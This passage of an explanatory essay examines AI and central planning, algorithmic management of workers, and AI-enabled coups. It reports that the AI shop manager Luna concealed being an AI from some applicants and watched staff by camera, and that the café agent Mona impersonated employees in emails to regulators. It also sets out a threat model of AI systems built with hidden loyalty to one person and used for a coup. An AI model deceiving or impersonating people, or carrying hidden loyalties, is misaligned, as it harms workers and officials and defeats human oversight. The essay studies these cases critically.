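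Shalizi also argued that some obvious ways to simplify the calculation fail. Accepting a less accurate plan saves little time, because computing time grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. As far as anyone knew, calculating only the shadow prices and letting firms do the rest was no easier than calculating the whole plan. Splitting the economy into independent parts doesn't work either, because every part needs labour. A planner could ignore the connections and have a separate computer plan each part, but then each computer would act much like a firm, and mismatches between their plans would cause much the same disorder as a market.

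Cockshott and Cottrell, by contrast, estimated that a plan for an economy with 10 million products and as many as 2,000 inputs per product would take about an hour to compute on a single 2006 processor. According to P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms*, Cockshott replied to Shalizi that critics of planning had assumed "pathologically inefficient" methods and ignored how few goods go into any one product.

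The estimates differ so much because they are for different problems. Cockshott and Cottrell's estimate of an hour is for adding up what a given plan requires, while Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years is for choosing the plan. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a response to his critics, Shalizi accepted that adding up is fast and noted that mathematicians had known suitable methods since the early nineteenth century. But adding up assumes that the planners have already decided how much of everything to make, where and when, and have picked a single method with fixed proportions of inputs for each good. At best, it is one step that they would have to repeat many times while looking for a good plan.

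Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* had gone a little further than adding up, because its algorithm starts from the machines and materials that exist. It compares each product's output with its target, penalises a shortfall much more than it rewards a surplus, and moves resources from the best-supplied industries to the worst-supplied. Cockshott estimated that a million products would take 10 to 100 billion steps, which is trivial for a modern computer. In trials on simulated economies, the first version left some resources unused, so he had to modify it. The targets still came from outside the algorithm, and only one industry made each product, so the hardest choices were missing here too.

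Shalizi's thousand years is an upper limit for linear programmes in general, and particular ones can be far easier. *Very Large-Scale Linear Programming* describes solving an airline crew-scheduling problem with 12,753,313 variables by breaking it into a series of small problems. Solution time grew little with the number of variables. Shalizi doubted that a national economy has the kind of structure that makes this possible, but he did not show that it doesn't. Programmes that computers could not solve in the 1990s now take seconds, and both hardware and methods have kept improving since he wrote.

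A central plan should be judged against what people would do without it, and it can be better than that while still being far from perfect. Cockshott and Cottrell argued that if finding an economy's ideal equilibrium is too hard for a planning computer, it is too hard for a market as well, since the traders have only their own limited brains and computers.

They claimed that planners would also be faster. A market approaches balance by trial and error, with firms building and closing plants along the way, whereas planners can do the trial and error on a computer and build once. They estimated that a market would take about a dozen times as long to adjust. That estimate assumes that the planners' table is right and that firms never run forecasts of their own before building.

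The number of equations is therefore no longer a good argument against central planning, because computers can do the arithmetic easily. For choices that really are proportional, the remaining obstacle is probably data quality. Two kinds of choice do not fit the method, however fast the computer is.

### Indivisible choices and new products

Linear programming assumes that if two plans are possible, so is any mixture of them. This assumption fails when something can't be built or run in fractions, such as a bridge or a flight. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, fuel and a runway whether it carries 5 passengers or 150. A planner deciding which of 50 possible railway lines to build faces more than a quadrillion combinations (2^50), and the value of each line depends on which others exist.

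Computers can rule out most of the combinations without checking each one, and they often find good answers to large problems of this kind, but no known method is fast for every such problem. Whether one exists is closely tied to the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. That question was still unsolved on 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

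In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly the work of solving some of the hardest problems must grow with their size. Independent researchers were still examining the result when Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reported it. Such a disproof would not by itself give planners a fast method, because the work could grow more slowly than experts had assumed and still take far too long. Markets have no special way to handle indivisible choices either. As Shalizi noted, large fixed costs tend to produce monopolies and undermine the theorems that markets are efficient.

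Leontief's table has no entry for a product that nobody has made. A planner can add one, but its numbers are guesses until somebody builds the product and other people try it. AI can propose far more candidates than a planning office could, and can improve the guesses by simulation. But an innovation budget like the one Cottrell and Cockshott proposed needs steel, laboratories and working hours. A plan has none to spare if it uses every resource for known wants, as the workshop did with its wool and labour. Shalizi raised this point about spare resources, but admitted he did not understand innovation well enough to say which arrangement promotes it best.

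### Planning by feedback

A central planner that cannot foresee everything can make a rough plan and correct it as reports come in. In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for planning. The authorities balked at the price, which the Cosmos Institute puts at more than a trillion dollars in today's money.

In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile began a much cheaper project, Cybersyn, which collected production reports from factories by telex. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes it as a feedback system in which factories reported almost as events happened, statistical software picked out unusual figures, and only selected problems went up to a higher level, where people decided what to do. Reporting only exceptions greatly reduces how much the centre has to read.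 But somebody has to define what is normal, and a factory that steadily makes shoes nobody likes would raise no alarm. The coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone could learn whether it made Chileans better off.

Shalizi thought that any plan would need feedback from the people who use the goods, because people are often wrong about what they will want. He knew of no feedback as rich and easy to use as sales. Cockshott and Cottrell also kept a market for consumer goods in their scheme, as a source for the final demand d.

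### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero's paper, published in June 2026, is mainly about a computer simulation in which a planner and two kinds of market run the same invented economies. Each economy has 150 sectors, 140 firms, ten regions and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner sees demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, solves Leontief's equation and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjust output and prices over ten rounds. The second, augmented market, which the paper calls a "meta-market", has smoother price changes and larger reserve supplies.

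A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality, poor quality, pollution and violations of rights. It combines these scores into one figure for welfare loss, using 25 sets of weights.

| | Mean loss, ten training worlds | Mean loss, five held-out worlds | Essential needs unmet in a simulated fuel crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.110 | 8% |
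| Market | 0.307 | 0.313 | 78% |
| Augmented market | 0.268 | 0.270 | 67% |

The planner beat the augmented market in every world and every set of weights. A program that searched for conditions under which the planner would do worse found none. The two were closest when capacity was short, when the planner's loss was 96 per cent of the augmented market's under one set of weights.

Fernández Salguero nevertheless argues that none of this shows planning is better, because the rules of the simulation favour the planner. Only the planner uses the production table, which shows that more bread requires more corn and coal. The firms neither buy inputs from one another nor respond to shortages further up the chain. They benefit too, since they can produce without obtaining inputs, but the planner gains more overall.

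The simulation also assigns firms to sectors at random. With 140 firms and 150 sectors, about 59 sectors should end up with no firm, and in the world that Fernández Salguero checked, 61 did (41 per cent). In a real market, a shortage of bread would attract bakers, but in the simulation no firm can enter an empty sector, however high the price goes. Those sectors get only small informal and reserve supplies, while the planner sets an output for every sector.

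Violations of rights count towards the loss, but the program sets the planner's violations to zero, so a planner that used forced labour would score the same on rights as one that let everybody refuse work. The planner also has a rule that raises essential supplies towards 94 per cent of demand. The program's markets have no rationing or emergency purchasing, although real market economies use both. The fuel-crisis result is therefore evidence for such a rule, whoever applies it.

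More runs do not help, because every world has the same flaws. Fernández Salguero tried another hundred worlds and the planner won them all, as one would expect. The held-out worlds are also a weak test, because four of the five come from families already in the training set. A fairer version would make everyone buy inputs from the same production network, let firms enter empty sectors, and count rights violations from what each system actually does.

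### Whose wants count, and how much

The simulation drew its welfare weights at random, but a real central planner would have to choose them. In Shalizi's example there would be 12 billion weights, one for every good in every place, and no human planner could have considered opinions about that many. He thought a dictator would have the same problem, because a dictator is also one person and would have to leave the details to officials. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but whoever filled in the details would still be making value judgements.

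AI makes the number of weights manageable. A model could estimate from people's choices how many blankets a particular family would give up for a coat, and a citizen could ask a chatbot what a plan would mean for her street before voting on it. People would still disagree about the weights, however. Suppose the workshop's coats go to mountain villages and its blankets go to the coast. Whether a coat is worth 6 points or 12 then depends partly on how much the villagers' comfort should count relative to that of people on the coast, which no data about either group can settle. Markets have this problem too, because they give more weight to the wants of people with more money.

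Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how language models handle one such trade-off. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned paid tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. These recipients earned a commission whether or not they succeeded. The tasks were mathematics problems and questions that required combining several facts. The researchers arranged them in 63 sequences of 50, grouped so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout a sequence. The mayor could therefore get more done by relying on a few recipients, but this left the others with little work.

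Efficiency was the number of tasks solved divided by the computing cost. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and close to 1 when one recipient gets nearly all of them. The score was efficiency multiplied by fairness, so a mayor who neglected either did badly. The researchers tested 20 models and some simple rules.

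| Who assigned the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: whoever has the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

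Shi and colleagues emphasise that skill at conversation did not predict the ranking. GPT-5 High came last although it was near the top of a popular chatbot leaderboard. Two one-line rules beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them.

The scoring may explain some of this. The instructions asked for both fairness and efficiency but did not give the formula, so a model that gave more weight to efficiency would lose points without having made a mistake. The scoring does not explain Grok 4's result, because Grok 4 was both less fair and less efficient than the rule of giving each task to whoever had received the fewest. It relied heavily on the test results about recipients that every mayor received at the start. Its allocations had a correlation of 0.88 with those results and only 0.26 with the returns that the recipients later produced.

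The experiment is a limited guide to human welfare, because the recipients were programs and the measure of their welfare was how many tasks they got. An equal number of tasks would not make people equally well off if some were ill or had children to support. The models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the ranking is also out of date.

The effects of wording are more relevant to the choice of weights. When Shi and colleagues made the models explain themselves in a single sentence, most became less fair. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards efficiency, but in their detailed figures, efficiency rose for five of the nine models tested this way and fell for four. Promising a reward for equal shares, or threatening a penalty for unequal ones, raised average fairness by 0.08 and lowered average efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Moral arguments for fairness had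 less than half as much effect on fairness. A government that used such a model would be setting some of the welfare weights through the wording of its instructions, even if it didn't mean to.

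## Directing people's work by software

Once a centre has a plan, thousands of people have to carry it out, and each needs to know what to do next. Organisations usually pass instructions down through managers. Managers cost money, take time and have interests of their own, which is one reason organisations stop growing.

### Layers of managers

The number of people who report directly to one manager is that manager's span of control. Take a firm of 4,096 workers in which everyone in charge looks after eight people. It needs 512 supervisors, 64 managers to look after the supervisors, 8 more above them and one head, which makes 585 managers altogether. In general, a firm with N workers and a span of s needs

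managers = (N − 1)/(s − 1).

An order from the head passes through four steps before it reaches a worker. If each step takes a day, a report of a fault on the shop floor takes four days to reach the top, and the answer takes another four to come back. Information is also lost on the way. If each step preserves 90 per cent of what matters in a message, 66 per cent is left after four steps. Some of it is lost without any intent to mislead, because a supervisor with eight people's problems has to summarise them. The rest is lost because of the principal-agent problem. A supervisor who has missed his target leaves that out of his report, and his own manager, whose bonus depends on the same figures, has little reason to ask.

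These losses make larger firms less efficient but don't set a maximum size. A firm 64 times as large needs only two more layers. On the same assumptions, 53 per cent of the message would get through instead of 66. If output fell in proportion, the larger firm would have to gain about 23 per cent per worker from its size to make up the loss. A steelworks might manage that with bigger furnaces, but a chain of hairdressers probably couldn't.

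Software could reduce the number of managers a firm needs by letting each one supervise more people. If each manager could supervise 64 people instead of 8, a firm with 4,096 workers would need 65 managers instead of 585, and an order from the top would be passed down only twice. But a manager with 64 people has an eighth as much time for each of them, so the change helps only if software takes over much of the supervising.

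### A workforce with one loyalty

The savings would be much larger if nobody in the firm had interests of their own. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would make such firms possible.

Large companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. Dai argued that they still stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. He attributed much of that cost to differences in what people want. Staff hide bad news and spend effort on looking good, and the firm spends money on checking up on them. If all the workers were AI systems trying to do what the chief executive wanted, they could trust the information they got from one another, and nearly all of this cost would disappear.

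Dai also expected savings from mergers between monopolies in different industries. Suppose a flour mill with no competitors can make a sack for £10 and charges bakers £16. A baker who values a sack at £14 won't buy it, so nobody gets the £4 that the sale would have created. If one company owned the mill and the bakery, it could charge itself £10 for the flour and bake the bread. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that an economy would produce the most if copies of one AGI controlled everything. Dai thought it quite plausible that some countries would see this, nationalise their productive resources, put them under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a single leader, and then outcompete countries that refused.

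This argument is about output, and another of Dai's examples shows how far output can diverge from welfare. A monopolist who knew exactly how much each customer valued a product could charge each of them a penny less than that. Every worthwhile sale would go through, so an economist would call the result efficient. But each customer would gain only a penny from the purchase, and the monopolist would keep the rest.

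Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that he found the argument compelling if AI systems reach human level and reliably do what their owner intends. But he saw problems that loyalty would not remove, since even perfectly loyal agents have to find out what the others are doing. In the large companies where he had worked, he had not been at odds with the company's aims, but its plan, to the extent that it had one, was too large and complex to understand easily.

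Dai answered that loyal divisions could run almost like separate companies, an idea he took from the economist Robin Hanson. The chief executive would look only for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah objected that the divisions would then survive or fail together, so the firm would no longer learn from which companies succeed. Dai replied that each division could keep its own accounts and the firm could close any that lost money. Mises's point about large enterprises applies here, because such accounts depend on prices from markets outside the firm, and an organisation that owned the whole economy would have no outside markets. It could calculate shadow prices instead, but those depend on the values the planners put in.

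By the end of the exchange, Shah accepted that principal-agent problems were significantly larger than the other costs. Dai was less sure, because Hanson had written that even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Both thought the argument was weaker for a collection of specialised AI services, because principal-agent problems could arise between those services. They disagreed about how large companies would become. Shah expected competition law to keep restraining them and worried more about governments that their citizens no longer controlled. Dai thought rivalry between countries would weaken such laws.

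*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* gives no estimate of the savings and assumes that the workers are AI systems. While people still do jobs such as cooking, nursing and driving, an AI loyal to the chief executive can replace a cook's managers, but the cook will still have her own interests, so whoever directs her needs to see what she does and give her a reason to do it.

### How software manages people

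Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or sanction people's work, meets both needs in a loop. In a warehouse, the software shows a picker which item to fetch and from which shelf. Her handheld scanner records when she picks it up. The software compares her time with a target of, say, 40 seconds, and adds the result to her score. At the end of the week, the score affects her bonus, her shifts or whether she keeps her job, and may also affect the following week's assignments.

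Once the firm has the software, using it to manage another picker costs very little, and each supervisor can look after far more people. But only the work the scanner records counts towards a picker's score. Suppose a pallet is blocking the aisle and a picker spends two minutes moving it. She saves time for everyone behind her, but her own score falls. A supervisor who saw this might have thanked her. Unless the scanner has a button for reporting blocked aisles, her local knowledge doesn't reach the centre, and she learns to walk round the pallet.

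Firms can also automate one part of the loop and leave the rest to people, as Mrs Fields did with its baking schedules. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) measured how much of the loop firms have automated. The study, done for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. It covered 15 uses of software. Four give instructions, for example by setting schedules or assigning clients. Seven monitor things such as working speed, location, tiredness and the tone of phone calls. The other four evaluate people by setting targets, rewarding good performance, penalising poor performance and keeping a leaderboard.

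OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the results.

| Share of firms with software that does this | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 uses | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructs workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitors workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluates workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools. The countries differed most in their use of software for sanctioning poor performance, which 67 per cent of firms had in the United States, compared with 4 per cent in the four European countries. Software for giving rewards was more common than software for sanctions in every country, with averages of 23 and 14 per cent across all six. According to TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, 55 per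 cent of American firms used software to monitor conversations, compared with 6 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in Japan.

The survey counted software that merely collects data about workers, even if it doesn't use AI, so an electronic time clock could make a firm an adopter. The 67 per cent is a share of firms, and it doesn't show how many workers the software has punished or whether a person made the final decision. Still, firms on both sides of the Atlantic can buy much the same products, so the gap between 67 and 4 per cent is probably due more to law, unions and custom than to what the technology can do. Among firms with none of the tools, managers gave high cost as the main reason. The second reason was staff resistance everywhere except the United States, where it was a lack of skills.

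Managers mostly liked the tools. Sixty per cent said that their own decisions had improved, because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. The reported gain in autonomy seems at odds with Labro and colleagues' evidence that American plants using more analytics delegated fewer decisions. Managers may feel more autonomous even when they make fewer decisions, or the two studies may have covered different kinds of firm.

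Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools also reported at least one problem. The most common, at 28 per cent, was that nobody knew who was accountable for a wrong decision. Another 27 per cent could not follow the software's logic, and the same share thought workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected. American managers often thought the tools made decisions less biased, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or more bias. The workers were not asked these questions.

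### An AI in charge of a shop

In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and put AI agents in charge of both. An AI agent is a model that can act on its own, in this case by sending emails, making phone calls and spending money.

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the books, candles and prints, set the prices and opening hours, and advertised for staff. It offered some applicants a job after one phone call of five to 15 minutes, and did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked.

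Fortune (2026) reported that Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, so they cannot lose wages because of Luna's errors. Ryan reported for the trade site RetailWire that Luna watches the staff through the shop's security cameras. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists privacy among the harms in its entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026).

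Some of Luna's mistakes were comic. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It chose a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because it had trouble with a location menu. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

A failed sale in June is more informative. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, visited the shop to buy two mugs. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline, and the employee on duty was not authorised to accept cash or a card. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Its payment links failed, its instructions contradicted one another, and the mugs arrived broken.

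The employee had the mugs, the customers and the local knowledge needed for the sale, and lacked only the authority to make it. When the till breaks in an ordinary shop, staff can usually write out a receipt and take cash. Luna's owners could fix this fault in an afternoon by allowing staff to sell things when Luna is offline. That would decentralise control a little, and the owners would have to anticipate the next such case.

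In August, an AI boss called Luna fired a human employee, which Andon Labs believes no AI boss had done before. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's own staff handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, and for months Luna issued milder warnings and arranged extra training.

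Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first proposed only a formal warning but later recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

So the dismissal is poor evidence that AI bosses are harsh. Luna was more lenient than its own rules, and it acted only after a person had asked a leading question. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have fired the worker much sooner. The dismissal is also poor evidence that software will apply rules as consistently as people hope, because rules can't protect workers once the software has lost them from memory. While Luna still had the handbook, a colleague who was late three times in a month would have received a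 formal warning, for far less than the dismissed worker had done.

Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and reported that the most advanced ones would also have fired the worker, while weaker ones hesitated more. Petersson found this more worrying than the dismissal itself. In the article that The Star republished, he warned that developers were increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people might not want to live with bosses like that. But the replays used the same leading prompt, and firing someone who is late three times out of four is not especially ruthless.

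### Eggs without a stove

At the Stockholm café, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, handles hiring and stock while human baristas make the coffee. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilos of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept going off. The baristas displayed Mona's odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

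A list of the café's equipment would have prevented the mistake with the eggs, so that mistake doesn't prove Hayek right about the person on the spot. With the tomatoes, Mona had the information that fresh ones spoil, but its solution ignored what makes a sandwich pleasant to eat. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds. In an earlier Andon Labs experiment, an agent ran a shop in the lunchroom of the AI company Anthropic and lost money. With a newer model and better stock-keeping tools, the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

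The damage stayed small because the baristas could answer back. They knew more than Mona about the kitchen and told it so, and nobody docked their pay for the uncooked eggs. If Mona had scored them on eggs sold per hour, they might have stayed quiet or tried cooking the eggs in the oven. Mona could also do harm that the baristas could not easily see. In its first two weeks, it impersonated two employees in emails to the city's regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

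Neither business has done well commercially. The café had made more than $5,700 in sales by early May, but Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that it had only $5,000 of its original budget left. The San Francisco shop had still not made a profit in August, though Andon Labs says it never expected one.

Both experiments are tiny, with a handful of staff, one dismissal and no comparable shop under a human manager. The staff also had guaranteed pay and an employer watching for mistakes, and few workers under an AI boss could count on either. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the San Francisco shop except to market Andon Labs. The firm does benefit from the publicity, but a company that only wanted to advertise AI managers would be unlikely to have publicised the problem with the eggs.

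The staff's own welfare is the least documented part. Ynetnews quotes other workers who called working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". That reaction matters for welfare even if the pay is good, but a few quotations cannot show how common it is or whether it fades.

### Pay, stress and autonomy

Evidence on larger groups comes mostly from simpler software. Uber is useful for studying effects on pay because its app chooses which driver to offer a trip to and how much to pay for it. Binns and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in the United Kingdom. They compared trips before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies the fare and the driver's pay from trip to trip.

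After the change, drivers earned less and Uber took a larger cut. Drivers also waited longer for work, their earnings became harder to predict, and inequality among them grew. Drivers who share their data with a study like this may not be typical, and a comparison over time can pick up other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. More competition could explain the longer waits, but it is a less convincing explanation for the larger cut, because Uber's own system sets how the fare is divided.

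Like Dai's monopolist, a platform that could tell the least each driver would accept could offer him a penny more, and every trip would still go ahead. The trip records cannot show whether Uber does this, but they do show that an algorithm can coordinate thousands of people while leaving them with less of the gain, which a count of completed trips would miss.

A Swedish survey for the think tank FEPS, which describes it as the first large quantitative analysis of its kind, found that algorithmic management was on average bad for warehouse workers. Those under more algorithmic control felt that they had less autonomy and a heavier workload. They also trusted their employer less and felt less trusted. The survey measured an association, which may partly arise because firms buy more software for warehouses that are already hectic or full of distrust.

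The OECD's review of other surveys found a similar pattern, including lower job satisfaction, more stress and more job insecurity. TUAC notes that in the Nordic evidence, the harm was smaller where workers had substantial influence over company decisions and a real part in introducing the software. Sweden has strong unions, but its warehouse workers still reported harm on average. So national institutions may matter less than whether workers in a particular warehouse can get a target changed.

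According to TUAC, 63 per cent of firms say they already consult their staff, but they mainly consulted managers. Asking a supervisor whether a 40-second target is reasonable is a poor substitute for asking the picker. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, studied consultation with workers in a laboratory experiment and called for larger trials in more sectors and countries.

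The 27 per cent of managers in the OECD survey who saw inadequate protection of health were giving an opinion, and the survey did not count injuries. A firm could measure how a faster target affects injuries by introducing it in half of its warehouses, chosen at random, and comparing their injury records with those of the other half, though its workers might reasonably object to the experiment.

Workers can gain from algorithmic management too. The OECD suggests that better-informed managers may make more consistent and objective decisions. A rota program that shares out Saturday shifts evenly is better than a supervisor who gives them all to people he dislikes. The benefit depends on who chooses the rule, since the same program could also be set to give the worst shifts to anyone who has complained.

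Software could direct office workers in much the same way. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues surveyed working-age people in all 27 EU countries for *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (2025) and found that over 90 per cent of workers use digital devices. Many employers could therefore start monitoring without buying new equipment. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes platforms that already use algorithms to control software developers and online teachers who work from home.

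### Limits in European law

European Union Directive 2024/2831 sets some limits on how software can direct platform work, which people get through an app or website such as Uber. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law.

Several of the rules restrict monitoring. A platform may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, record private conversations, or collect data while the worker is not working or offering to work. It also may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union. These bans would stop a platform from collecting some information a planner might find useful, such as which drivers are desperate for money and which are about to organise a strike.

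Platforms have to tell workers what their automated systems monitor and which decisions those systems make or support. Workers can demand an explanation of a decision and ask for a person to review it. Only a person may suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. The directive also makes it easier for platform workers to establish that they are employees. It presumes employment where the facts show that the platform controls and directs them, unless the platform proves otherwise.

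These rules would not cover Andon Market even if it were in Paris, because it is a shop with ordinary employees. Most warehouses would be excluded for the same reason. The EU's separate AI Act covers management tools only if they use AI. The OECD reports that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for an initiative on algorithmic management, and that the debate includes whether to ban collecting certain data about workers in general.

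The rule that a human must make any decision to dismiss someone could also prove weak in practice. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the training and authority to overrule the software, and by protecting those people from punishment when they do. But it does not specify how long a decision should take. If software sends one employee 400 recommended suspensions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a driver's score, but not to discover that his three missed pick-ups were all at a hotel whose entrance is marked in the wrong place on the map.

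## Securing obedience with fewer human helpers

A government that wants obedience from everyone needs people to make arrests, guard prisoners and keep files, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership seized power in Moscow and expected the KGB's special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

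Refusal often fails, though. When Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the army replaced him and sent his troops in under another commander. They and other units killed an unknown number of people. One officer's refusal matters little if his replacement will carry out the order. Rulers are in trouble when many soldiers refuse at once, and each soldier is more likely to refuse if he expects the others to.

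### Replacing the people who might refuse

Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check on their power, because an AI workforce could be loyal to a single person.

This could happen openly. A president who is commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to want military robots to obey him. Suppose the manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which takes priority. If he later orders them to surround parliament, they might obey. It could also happen in secret, if the head of an AI company had its systems build hidden loyalty to him into each new generation, until an army bought systems that had it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to hack into the army's robots. The plotters would not need to control the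 whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, it said these abilities were far beyond existing systems. Software has improved greatly since then, but no army has replaced its infantry with robots. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If the robots could do soldiers' work, a ruler could afford many of them at that price.

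Events may not go this way, for several reasons. Forethought concedes that armies will be cautious and that methods of detecting hidden loyalties may improve. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems, but adds that several companies may stay close to the frontier and that ordinary people may have access to strong AI too. However, competition between companies protects a country only if its army buys from more than one of them. Forethought recommends this, along with a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI for a coup, but admits that a powerful leader might remove such safeguards.

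Long before robots can replace soldiers or police, a ruler can use software to monitor the police and make it more dangerous for them to refuse orders. The best-documented example is in Xinjiang, in north-western China.

### Identifying people and predicting resistance

Since late 2016, the Chinese government has subjected Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass detention and forced political indoctrination. One of its main tools has been the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that combines information about residents and flags people for officers to investigate. For the 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch researchers obtained the phone app that officers used and had a security company reverse-engineer it. They had no access to the central system, so they learned more about what data it collected than about how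 it processed them.

The platform linked everything it held on a person to their national identity number. Officers entered each person's height to the centimetre, blood type, bank account and religious and political status. The platform tracked people's movements through cameras, checkpoints and devices that pick up phone signals. It also drew on records of electricity use, petrol stations and parcel deliveries.

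ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned her identity card and looked into the camera at a shopping-centre checkpoint in 2019, and an alarm went off. She usually avoided the scan by claiming that she had left her card at home and acting like a rich student from the Han majority who couldn't be bothered with security, but this time she forgot. Her trick depended on guards who would let her skip the machine, so it would not work at an unstaffed gate that stayed shut until it had a scan.

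The IJOP seems to have relied mostly on simple rules to predict who might cause trouble. If someone drove a car registered to another person, the system prompted an officer to investigate. Other grounds for suspicion included using more electricity than normal, avoiding the front door, staying abroad "too long" and using any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed.

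Even a far better predictor would flag mostly innocent people, because very few people plan violence. If 1 in 10,000 of the 13 million did, that would be 1,300 people. A system that flagged 99 per cent of them and only 1 per cent of everyone else would pick out 1,287 plotters and about 130,000 others, so more than 99 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent.

Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the flagged behaviours had no clear link to terrorism, and that stopping real terrorists did not seem to be a central goal. The authorities appeared to want as many "untrustworthy" people as possible in detention. False alarms would be a serious problem for police who wanted to catch terrorists, but for authorities with this aim, a false alarm wastes little more than an officer's time.

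At this stage, though, the technology required more human helpers. Officers' time was scarce because each flag created work for someone. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents. That is one official for every 65 of the 13 million residents, although they may not all have served at once. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red.

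The app also monitored the officers who used it, recording where they were when they filed a report and scoring how well they completed their tasks. As part of the wider campaign, the authorities detained officials they suspected of disloyalty. An officer who wanted to treat a neighbour leniently therefore had to hide it from his supervisors, at some risk to himself.

### What Chinese police use now

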